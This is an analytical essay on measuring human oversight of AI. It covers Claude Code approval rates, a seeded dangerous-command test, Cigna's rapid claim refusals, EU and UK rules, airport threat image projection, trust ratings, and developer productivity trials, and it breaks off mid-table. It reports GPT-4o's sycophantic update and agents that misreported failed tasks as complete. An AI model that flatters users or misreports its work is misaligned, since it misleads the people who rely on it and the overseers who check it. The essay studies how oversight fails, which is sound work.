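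A fall in interventions can also look like good news. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic says these users needed to intervene less often, which may well be right, as may its account of the rising interruptions elsewhere. But if a rise can mean closer watching and a fall can mean fewer errors, we can't judge oversight from the count alone.

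Anthropic also looked at its public API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own products. Some form of human involvement appeared in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks and 67% of those on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. The gap means that a count of approvals covers less of the work on complex tasks. This may be because approving every step gets less practical as the number of steps grows, rather than because people care less about these tasks.

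### What would separate carelessness from a change of strategy

The most useful figure would be the share of harmful actions that users stop before any damage is done. As users gain experience, this share should fall if they have become careless, and hold steady or rise if they have found a better way to supervise. The measure would need to record timing, because an interruption ten minutes after an agent has deleted a database counts the same in Anthropic's figures as one just before the deletion. Following the same people over time on similar tasks would also help, as would reporting interruptions separately for sessions with and without automatic approval.

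Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the share at 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

An approval rate of 97% could mean that people are clicking without reading, but a perfectly careful user would also approve nearly all commands if nearly all of them were harmless. Anthropic adds that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they do object to some things. But people may reject a plan just because they want to change it, whereas a routine command leaves little to discuss.

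Anthropic therefore ran a test with a known right answer. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it was about. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran.

Only 143 of the 1,053 testers rejected it (13.6%, with a 95% interval of about 12% to 16%). Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

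This is fairly strong evidence that asking users to approve every action is a weak check. The decline over the session fits approval fatigue, although testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest all along. The testers had less to lose than most users, since they weren't working on their own code. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was announcing that an automated check would replace most of the prompts. Still, real users would have to catch such commands at several times the testers' rate to catch even half of them.

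The test makes switching to automatic approval look less reckless, because users who switch may be giving up a check that caught very little. But it doesn't show that watching the agent and interrupting it works any better. To test that, Anthropic would need to give another group of testers the same dangerous command while the agent ran without prompts, and record how many stopped it in time. Including both new and experienced users would show whether people get better at interrupting with experience.

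Even a good result in software might not carry over to other work. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can test it and compare versions before releasing it. In law or medicine, checking the output may take as much expertise as producing it.

### 1.2 seconds per refusal

Review time seems harder to misinterpret than approvals. One of the best-documented cases of fast sign-off is at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal records, that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

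Cigna's system, PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), compares the treatment on a bill with a list of diagnoses for which the company considers it necessary. If the two don't match, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor at Cigna who signs the refusal. Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors signed refusals in batches without seeing patient records. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had handled.

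At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours. If the doctors had spent just one minute on each, they would have needed 5,000.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a statement that July, Cigna Healthcare (2023) described PxDx as simple software that matches codes, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". It said that the process covered about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and took place after treatment, so nobody was denied care. It also said that refusals through PxDx made up less than 1% of its claims and that most patients had nothing extra to pay.

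These points concern how much harm the system did, not how much the doctors contributed. A doctor's signature is poor evidence of a medical review here, because 1.2 seconds is too little time for medical judgement. If a claim can be decided just by matching two codes, no such judgement is needed and the signature adds nothing.

The review time doesn't show how many refusals were wrong, however. ProPublica describes one wrong refusal. Nick van Terheyden had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer found that the test had been medically necessary. Cigna had estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal, so even a very low number of successful appeals would be weak evidence that the decisions were good.

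The dispute is still in court. In 2025, a federal judge allowed part of a proposed class action to go ahead, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (August 2026) shows that the two sides were still questioning witnesses.

Review time is most useful for detecting careless reviews. Nobody can read a patient's file in a second, so a very short time rules out a careful review. A long time doesn't establish that the review was careful, because leaving a claim open during lunch also raises a reviewer's average. If an insurer set a minimum of two minutes per claim, its doctors could meet it by leaving each claim open without reading the file.

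### Legal standards for human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit and law enforcement. It requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people responsible must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to

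- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- interrupt the system, for example with a stop button

For certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, the Act requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. It allows exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control.

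Article 14 sets no minimum override rate, review time or share of errors caught. Most of the items it lists concern what reviewers are able to do. A provider can show that a stop button exists and works without showing that anyone would press it in time. The word "effectively" arguably requires more, but the Article doesn't specify how to demonstrate that oversight is effective.

The high-risk rules don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but an amendment moved the date to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and credit, as the National Law Review reports. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028.

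The European Commission has not yet issued its promised guidelines on meeting these requirements. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) explain which systems count as high-risk. Neither set will be binding. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the drafts clarify that adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk category.

British guidance is more specific about what counts as a real review. Under UK data protection law, a decision is "solely automated" if no human is meaningfully involved, and significant decisions of this kind require extra safeguards. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces this law, updated its draft guidance in March. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer should assess the decision while it can still change, be able to influence the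 outcome, have the authority to alter it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant data into account. Reviewers should do this for every decision, not just in occasional spot checks, and organisations should record how the person was involved. The consultation on the draft closed on May 29, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*.

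The ICO also examined how employers use automated recruitment tools, and most employers believed that their managers made the decisions and the tools only assisted. But the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes an employer whose tool rates candidates green, amber or red. The manager has been trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button to reject the candidates.

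If reviewers spend minutes on green candidates but only seconds on red ones, a log of approvals would not reveal the difference, and an average review time could hide it. Reporting review times and overrides separately for each colour would be more informative. Likewise, insurance claims that the software recommends paying could be reported separately from those it recommends refusing.

In 2019 the ICO advised organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the AI and cannot demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its output, according to a summary on the law blog Data Protection Report (2019). This is a sensible use of agreement rates. A high rate is a reason to look more closely, but the reviewer can still show that she did her job. Her evidence, such as written reasons, is also a proxy. A reviewer can paste the same reasons into every file, and even sincere reasons don't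 show how many errors she missed.

### Inserting known errors

Airports test more directly whether their reviewers notice problems. Security officers check X-rays of thousands of bags, and almost none contain a bomb or a gun, so an officer who approved every bag would almost always be right. Many airports use threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a real passenger's bag. The system records whether the officer reports the weapon and shows her the result.

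An officer's hit rate, the h in the formula above, is the share of inserted weapons that she reports. At many airports, if an officer's hit rate is too low, EU rules require her to retrain and pass a test before she returns to work. The average hit rate was 88% at the European airport studied in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022).

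Seeded errors solve the main problem with the override rate, because the evaluator knows which cases are wrong. Anthropic's test with the dangerous command worked the same way. An insurer could add invented claims that contain known mistakes to Dora's and Emil's work, as long as it made sure the claims never affected a real patient. Dora would catch nearly all of the mistakes and Emil about 1%.

The hit rate has to be read alongside the false-alarm rate, since an officer who reports every bag would catch every weapon. The inserted cases also have to resemble the errors that matter. Anthropic used a clearly dangerous command, and its testers would presumably have caught subtle ones even less often.

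Reviewers may also recognise the inserted items. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 officers rate 600 of these images. The officers judged that 24% contained visible flaws, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and that 26% showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. At least one problem was present in 34% of the images. Such problems were much more common when the system had added the weapon to loose items in a tray (65%) than to a bag (8%).

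If officers recognised all of those images as tests and always reported them, an overall hit rate of 88% would mean that they caught only 82% of the realistic ones:

(0.88 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34) = 0.82

This is probably too pessimistic, because an officer can find an image odd without realising it is a test. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the system still serves its purpose but airports should reduce the flaws. Officers may also learn to look for badly inserted images instead of weapons, and practice would then raise their scores without making passengers safer.

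How often the errors appear also matters, because people are worse at finding things they rarely see. This is one reason airports insert extra weapons. As long as officers can't tell the inserted weapons from real ones, the extra practice should help them find both. But if an insurer inserts errors for a one-month audit and then stops, its reviewers may become less alert, and that month's hit rate will overstate how well they catch errors afterward. Telling reviewers that an audit is under way would probably make the overstatement worse.

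Finally, it takes many inserted errors to judge one person. A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 has a hit rate of 80%, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 58% to 92%. A colleague who catches 12 of 20 has an interval from about 39% to 78%, so the two could easily be equally good. If a reviewer catches 160 of 200, the interval narrows to between 74% and 85%. Anthropic's test had over a thousand testers, so it could estimate the average precisely, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, which is far too few to rank them. If an insurer keeps inserted errors reasonably rare by making one claim in a hundred a test, a reviewer has to work through 20,000 claims to see 200 tests.

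## Ratings of trust and satisfaction: the food-judgement experiments

Asking people whether they trust an AI or find it helpful takes much less work than inserting known errors. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether such ratings show how well people make decisions with an AI's help. Participants gave higher ratings to the version of an AI whose mistakes they were worse at catching.

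Participants from an online work platform saw photos of 24 meals. For each meal, the question was whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI, which the researchers had set up to be right 75% of the time, also answered the question. For half of the meals, it explained its answer by showing photos of four meals it had identified as similar. For the other half, it listed the main ingredients it had recognised. Either kind of explanation could reveal a mistake. For example, the ingredient list for a plate of apples and beets included avocado and bacon.

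One group of 183 people predicted the AI's answers, a common way to test whether explanations help people understand an AI. Another 102 people made the decision themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's answers with explanations, 19 saw the answers alone and 18 had no AI.

| | Examples | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Trust among people predicting the AI's answer (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Trust among people making the decision (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
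| Deciders' accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Deciders' accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The people predicting the AI's answer trusted the version with examples more, while the people making the decision trusted the version with ingredients more. Most of the decision-makers also preferred the ingredient version (63%) and found it more helpful (68%). But when the AI was wrong, the decision-makers were right 15 percentage points less often with ingredients than with examples.

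This made no clear difference to their overall accuracy, because the AI was usually right. Weighting the figures in the table by how often the AI was right and wrong gives

examples: 0.75 × 78% + 0.25 × 63% ≈ 74%

ingredients: 0.75 × 81% + 0.25 × 48% ≈ 73%

The examples were better at helping people catch errors, but an evaluator who looked only at overall accuracy would have concluded that the explanations were equally good. That conclusion might be fair if all wrong answers were equally bad and the AI's accuracy stayed the same. By the table's figures, the ingredient version would be slightly better with an AI that was right more than 83% of the time, though the three-point difference in its favour could easily be due to chance.

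Ratings were a better guide to whether to give explanations at all. Participants who saw either kind of explanation trusted the AI more than those who saw none (3.56 against 3.17) and were more accurate (74% against 68%). But they were no more accurate than if they had copied the AI every time.

### Attention and thinking aloud

Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the two groups disagreed because people have to study the AI's explanation to predict its answer. The group making predictions found the ingredient lists more mentally demanding than the examples, and may have preferred the examples for that reason. People making the decision could skip the explanation and accept the AI's answer. The researchers suspect that many did this when they saw a list of ingredients, and that the list also made the AI look more competent.

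This account is plausible, but the experiments did not measure attention directly. The tasks also differed in that people predicting the AI's answer saw the true fat content of each meal, while people making the decision did not. Knowing the right answer may change which explanation seems trustworthy. To separate the effect of attention from that of knowing the answer, researchers could ask some of the people making the decision to describe each explanation before they answer, and see whether their preferences move towards those of the prediction group.

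A third study came close to doing this. Eleven people, mostly graduate students, made the same decisions in person while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the examples, like the people who had predicted the AI's answer and unlike those who had made the decisions online. Buçinca and colleagues think that talking about the explanations made participants think harder about them, which would mean that the researchers changed the behaviour they were trying to observe.

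The result is unlikely to be chance. If each person had a 37% chance of preferring the examples, the share among the online deciders, at least eight out of eleven would do so only about 2% of the time. But graduate students may have different preferences from online workers. The students' opinions also weren't a good guide to their behaviour, even though they were thinking aloud. Many said that errors were easier to spot with examples, yet they agreed with the AI's wrong answers more often when it gave examples.

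This is a problem for companies that test a tool by watching people use it. A manager who has to talk an observer through a contract summary will probably read it more carefully than she would in her normal work, and may prefer a different tool as a result.

### What the food experiments can't show

The differences in trust were small, at 0.15 and 0.24 points on a five-point scale, and each decider saw only about three wrong answers with each kind of explanation. But the researchers repeated both online experiments and got the same main results, so those results are less likely to be due to chance.

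It is harder to know whether the findings apply to real work. As in most of the reliance experiments, the participants were online workers with little at stake. The decision task took about ten minutes and paid $5. Buçinca and colleagues doubt that high stakes alone make people study an explanation, and cite evidence that people often avoid effortful thinking even in medical diagnosis.

The experiments also compared two versions of an AI rather than two kinds of people. They show that people can catch fewer errors when using the version with the higher average rating, but not that individuals who trust an AI more catch fewer of its errors. An employer therefore can't use these results to justify picking out careless staff by their trust ratings.

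### Thumbs-up feedback and GPT-4o

Chatbot companies collect far more ratings, through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. They can use these to train a model as well as evaluate it, which creates a risk that the food experiments didn't have. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

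OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During training, the company scores a model's responses with several "reward signals", such as whether the response is correct, safe and helpful, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

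A simplified example shows how adding a signal can do this. Suppose a manager misreads a clause, and the model can either correct her or agree with her. The main signal gives the correction 0.8 and the agreement 0.5, but users' feedback gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If feedback has a weight of w, then

total score = (1 − w) × main signal + w × user feedback

The correction wins by 0.72 to 0.58 when feedback has a weight of 20%, but the agreement wins by 0.70 to 0.60 when the weight is 50%. The two responses tie at 37.5%. Below that weight, feedback can make the model more pleasant without changing which response wins. Above it, training teaches the model to agree with her mistake, even though the correction still scores higher on the main signal.

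OpenAI's account doesn't establish how much of the problem came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company called the account an early assessment and said that other changes, such as those to ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, may also have contributed.

The tests before release had a similar weakness. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared it with the old one, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If users reward agreement in both training and testing, a model that has become too agreeable will pass. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the release process included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because the users who had tried it seemed to like it, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

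User feedback did help OpenAI discover the problem after the release. The problem was clear after the company had monitored feedback and other signals for two days. Ratings can therefore reveal sycophancy when it is blatant enough to annoy people, but a model that agrees with users a little too often may never annoy them.

OpenAI has since said it will block a release over behaviour problems even when user tests look good. In its first statement about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

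### How users rated potentially disempowering conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) compared short-term and later reactions in conversations with Claude. They focused on disempowerment, which they define as a person's beliefs becoming less accurate, their value judgements becoming less their own, or their actions no longer matching their values. A chat log rarely shows what someone truly values, so they mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning that a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes. For example, Claude might confirm a user's theory that the government is persecuting him, declare someone's partner "toxic", or write a break-up message that the user sends unchanged.

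Severe cases were rare. Anthropic estimates that, of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, about 1 in 1,300 had severe potential for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for distorted value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions.

To see how users rated such conversations, the researchers used a separate sample of over 500,000 that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. But the share was well below average when there were signs that a user had actually made a distorted value judgement or taken a distorted action, and above average when there were signs that a user had adopted a false belief.

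People may enjoy being disempowered until they find out how it has harmed them. The difference between actions and beliefs fits this, because people learn that something went wrong when a message they send gets a bad reaction, but they may never find out that a theory they believe is false.

However, this pattern partly follows from how the researchers identified the cases. They often recognised a distorted action from an expression of regret, such as "I should have listened to my own intuition". A user who writes this is more likely to click thumbs-down. Signs of a false belief included "you've opened my eyes", which usually comes from a satisfied user. A better test would identify these outcomes without relying on users' comments about them, for example by checking users' beliefs against known facts.

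The higher ratings for conversations with disempowerment potential are less affected by this problem, but they could have an innocent explanation. Someone who asks for help with a delicate message, gets a good one and sends it may be right to be pleased. Her conversation could still get the label, which means only that it could have distorted her actions. People who click the rating buttons may also differ from other users, and Anthropic notes that they probably rate conversations that were unusually good or bad.

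The classifier is another source of uncertainty. More than 95% of its labels were within one level of a human's on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. But the analysis grouped moderate cases with severe ones, which makes that standard lenient. A classifier could meet it while labelling many mild cases as moderate.

Sharma and colleagues also examined whether training on preferences would make the problem worse. Companies often train a "preference model" to predict which responses people will like, then use its scores to train the chatbot. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering responses, had Claude answer each one up to 32 times, and used a preference model to pick the best answer. Selecting answers this way neither raised nor lowered the share of disempowering responses by much. The preference model had been trained to favour honest and harmless responses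 as well as helpful ones, which may explain why it didn't favour disempowering responses, even though users seemed to.

### Experiments with agreeable chatbots

Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell how the same users would have rated a different response. Experiments can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to more or less agreeable chatbots.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Those given a sycophantic chatbot rated its responses about 9% higher for quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They were also more convinced that they had been in the right, and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

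The researchers had only the participant's side of each conflict, so they couldn't tell whether that person should apologise. They therefore asked another 804 people to read about invented conflicts and imagine being the person asking for advice. The conflicts were based on cases in which an online community had judged that person to be in the wrong. A sycophantic response again got higher ratings, and it lowered people's willingness to make amends by 28%. Both results concern what people said they would do rather than their actual behaviour.

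In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students to fix two faulty machine-learning programs, one with a chatbot that tended to confirm their misconceptions and one with a chatbot that tended to correct them. On a scale from 0% (the faulty program) to 100% (the researchers' fully repaired version), the students' programs improved by an average of 49% with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the agreeable one. Yet there was no clear difference in how helpful, reliable or enjoyable they found the two chatbots.

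Half the students noticed no difference between the chatbots, and another fifth noticed only things like formatting or tone. Some blamed themselves for the poor results, saying they had asked the wrong questions. This self-blame may be an important reason bad advice doesn't always get bad ratings. For example, a manager whose chatbot misses a clause may decide she should have asked about it.

Students did rate the corrective chatbot's session higher when the researchers asked how much the program had improved. They could see the program's accuracy as they worked, so they had some evidence for this rating. With only 24 students, the study could have missed a modest difference in the other ratings. Still, asking people about the result seems more useful than asking about the chatbot, at least when they can see the result.

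More recently, Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions about how agreeable to be. In an automated test, a simulated user kept pushing the model towards wrong answers. The version told to put accuracy above agreement ended up right 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the model without special instructions and 9% for a highly sycophantic version.

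The researchers then had 200 people each discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. On a five-point scale, satisfaction averaged 3.76 for the accuracy-first version and 4.41 for the ordinary model, which had no special instructions. People also found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less trustworthy than the ordinary model. Their ratings of the ordinary model and the highly sycophantic one did not clearly differ, even though the two had very different scores in the automated test.

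The policy questions had no correct answer, and the accuracy scores came from a different task, so this doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers. The accuracy-first version may also have sounded colder, and Naveed and Fain acknowledge they can't separate the effect of its tone from that of its willingness to disagree. If tone is the cause, a company could perhaps make an accurate chatbot more popular without making it agree more.

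In a second experiment, 198 people revised emails with feedback from one of the versions. Their writing improved by about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 5, with no clear difference between versions. The emails were fairly easy to write, so better advice may have had little room to help. But the study gives no reason to think a less agreeable chatbot would have been less useful.

### What ratings are good for

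Ratings are probably most useful for predicting whether people will keep using a tool. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people were also more willing to return to the chatbot with higher ratings. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot and chose one to continue with. A majority (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one, and they tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

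An employer has good reason to want this information, because even a very accurate tool is no help if staff stop using it. But people can keep using a tool without benefiting from it. In a three-week trial with 1,364 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that participants rated conversations with the sycophantic chatbot as more helpful than those with the neutral one. They also ended up slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The researchers scheduled the conversations, so the trial doesn't show how often people would have come back on their own.

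Ratings are also useful for finding faults that users can see, such as a chatbot that misunderstands the request or takes too long. OpenAI still considers thumbs-down clicks useful because they usually mean something went wrong. A missing thumbs-down is much weaker evidence that nothing went wrong. This is a particular problem with AI agents, whose users often see only a report of the work. In tests with simulated users, *PersonaCUABench* (2026) found that agents sometimes misreported what they had done, so failed tasks could seem complete.

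Users' ratings may also contain information missing from the chat log. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) examined about 5,000 rated conversations with an assistant for cooking and home repairs. Outside reviewers' ratings correlated at 0.70 with each other but only 0.24 with the users' own. Users may have known things the reviewers couldn't, such as how the meal tasted, or they may have rated less consistently. Either way, a company can't assume that reviewers' ratings measure the same thing as users' ratings.

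The wording of a question can greatly affect the ratings. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, people rated a sycophantic chatbot higher than a neutral one for emotional support and for making them feel valued, but not clearly higher for practical advice and new perspectives. A single question about satisfaction would have combined these judgements. For a tool that summarises contracts, an evaluator could ask separately whether it was pleasant to use, whether it saved effort and whether the summary was complete.

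The last question is best asked later, because a manager might give a summary five stars on the day she reads it and one star when her supplier suspends the service under a clause the summary left out. Waiting helps only if she finds out about the mistake. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 people chose a book under different conditions, including some in which a chatbot tried to influence their choice. They were about equally confident in every condition that the book was a good fit. Their confidence ratings can't show whether the books did suit them equally well, and someone who never reads the other books has nothing to compare her choice with.

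## Reported speed and accepted suggestions: the software developer trials

GitHub Copilot, an early AI assistant for programmers, suggests the next few lines of code as someone types. The programmer accepts or ignores each suggestion, and in doing so rates the AI's output without filling in a survey. The acceptance rate is the share of suggestions that programmers accept. GitHub's researchers favoured this measure in 2022 because it correlated with how productive programmers felt.

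Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022), in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, tested which usage measure best tracked how productive people said they were with Copilot. They emailed a survey to 17,420 people using a free preview of Copilot and matched 2,047 replies to four weeks of usage records. The survey asked how far people agreed with twelve statements, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot", and the researchers averaged the answers into a productivity score. The acceptance rate correlated with this score at 0.24, more strongly than any other usage measure. The correlation was still weak, accounting for about 6% of the variation in scores (0.24² ≈ 0.06).

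Users accepted about 27% of suggestions, and just under half of those were still unchanged ten minutes later. The correlation between how much accepted code survived and how productive users felt was zero. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that even a flawed suggestion can be a useful template. Another possibility is that people remember the moment the code appeared better than the minutes they spent repairing it.

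The study validated one proxy against another, since feeling productive is also only a stand-in for getting more done. Let a be the correlation between accepting suggestions and feeling productive, and b the correlation between feeling productive and being productive. The correlation between accepting suggestions and being productive can then lie anywhere in the range

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

With a = 0.24 and b = 0.5, the range is −0.72 to 0.96, so the survey can't show whether people who accept more suggestions get more done.

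Ziegler and colleagues acknowledged this, citing a small experiment in which people liked Copilot but finished no faster than with an older tool. They also warned that the company could raise the acceptance rate by cutting each suggestion in half. For example, a programmer who accepts 27 out of 100 suggestions would accept 54 out of 127 if Copilot showed only the first half of each, then offered the second half whenever the programmer accepted the first. The rate would rise from 27% to 43% for the same code.

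### METR's 2025 trial

Timing people avoids relying on how productive they feel. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) describes a trial in which programmers had to write a simple web server as quickly as possible, and those with Copilot were 56% faster. But the exercise was short and self-contained, whereas most professional programmers spend their time changing large existing programs. The model's training data also probably included many similar programs.

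*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on open-source projects, whose code is public. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

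Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. Developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. After each task they reported how long it had taken, including any changes that a reviewer asked for. The researchers calculated the effect as

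S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

| Source of the estimate | Change in time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economics experts' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Recorded times | +19% |

The developers were slower with AI but believed it had saved them 20% of their time. Because the trial had only 16 people, the size of the slowdown is uncertain (the confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%), but even a 2% slowdown is far from a 20% saving.

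Assigning AI by task removes several other explanations for the difference. If a company compares staff who often use AI with staff who rarely do, the frequent users may be better programmers or have easier work. In METR's trial, each developer did some tasks with AI allowed and some without, so differences in skill largely cancel out. The coin flip also spreads hard tasks evenly on average, and the forecasts help to correct any remaining imbalance. The AI-allowed tasks happened to be slightly harder. They took 34% longer in the raw averages and 19% longer after the researchers adjusted for difficulty.

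The developers also defined the tasks before the coin flip, so using AI couldn't make them look more productive by changing what counted as a task. Earlier field experiments had found that AI raised output by 14% to 51%, but they measured output in lines of code, commits or pull requests. In METR's trial, developers wrote 47% more lines per forecast hour of work when they could use AI. Counting lines would therefore have shown a large gain, even though the recorded times showed a slowdown.

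Shore (2026) explains how companies can copy this design in *Measuring AI's Impact on Delivery Speed*. He recommends collecting the estimates before the coin flip because people who expect to use AI will give lower ones. He also recommends alternating between tasks with and without AI instead of comparing this year with last year. Many companies simplify their approval process when they introduce AI, so a before-and-after comparison would attribute the effects of both changes to AI.

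The recorded times were self-reports too, but reporting how long a task has just taken is much easier than estimating how long it would have taken in other circumstances. Becker and colleagues also had screen recordings of much of the work, and other ways of measuring the time gave a similar slowdown.

### Why the developers thought they were faster

The developers had little chance to discover their mistake. They did each task only once, either with or without AI, so they couldn't compare the two times. Each developer completed about 15 tasks, roughly half of them with AI, and the tasks ranged from minutes to hours. A difference of 19% is very hard to notice in so few tasks of such different lengths. Without clear feedback, they may have kept their initial belief, since their estimate moved only from 24% to 20%.

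The developers had a fair idea of which tasks would take long. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. But they misjudged the effect of AI on how long tasks took.

The developers may also have misjudged their speed because working with AI felt easier. In the screen recordings, developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the AI's output and doing nothing visible. Some said that working with AI was less tiring. An hour of reading and waiting may well feel shorter than an hour of difficult programming. The extra code could have had a similar effect, because developers who produce more may assume that the work went quickly.

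Inexperience may also explain the mistaken belief, as only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. However, those who had used it were slowed down by a similar amount. The trial can't separate these explanations. Researchers could test them by showing some developers their average times with and without AI during the study and seeing whether their estimates improve.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they may have used it where it didn't help. They knew their projects so well that they needed little help. The projects were large and complex, and the AI lacked knowledge about them that nobody had written down. The AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. A rate near 44% would still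 compare well with Copilot's 27%, although the two tools work differently.

These findings come from experts using early-2025 tools on code they knew very well. They are weak evidence of how fast the same people would be with today's agents, which can often finish a whole task on their own.

### When developers won't work without AI

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers (ten of them from the first trial) and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026) that the data were unreliable. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced completion time by 18% for returning developers, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. It estimated a 4% reduction for new recruits, with an interval from 15% less time to 9% more.

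The main difficulty was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. More of them refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably added to the refusals. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

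Leaving out one such task can reverse the result. Suppose a developer has eight ordinary tasks that each take 2 hours by hand and 2.1 hours with AI, and one task that suits AI perfectly.

| Tasks | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Change |
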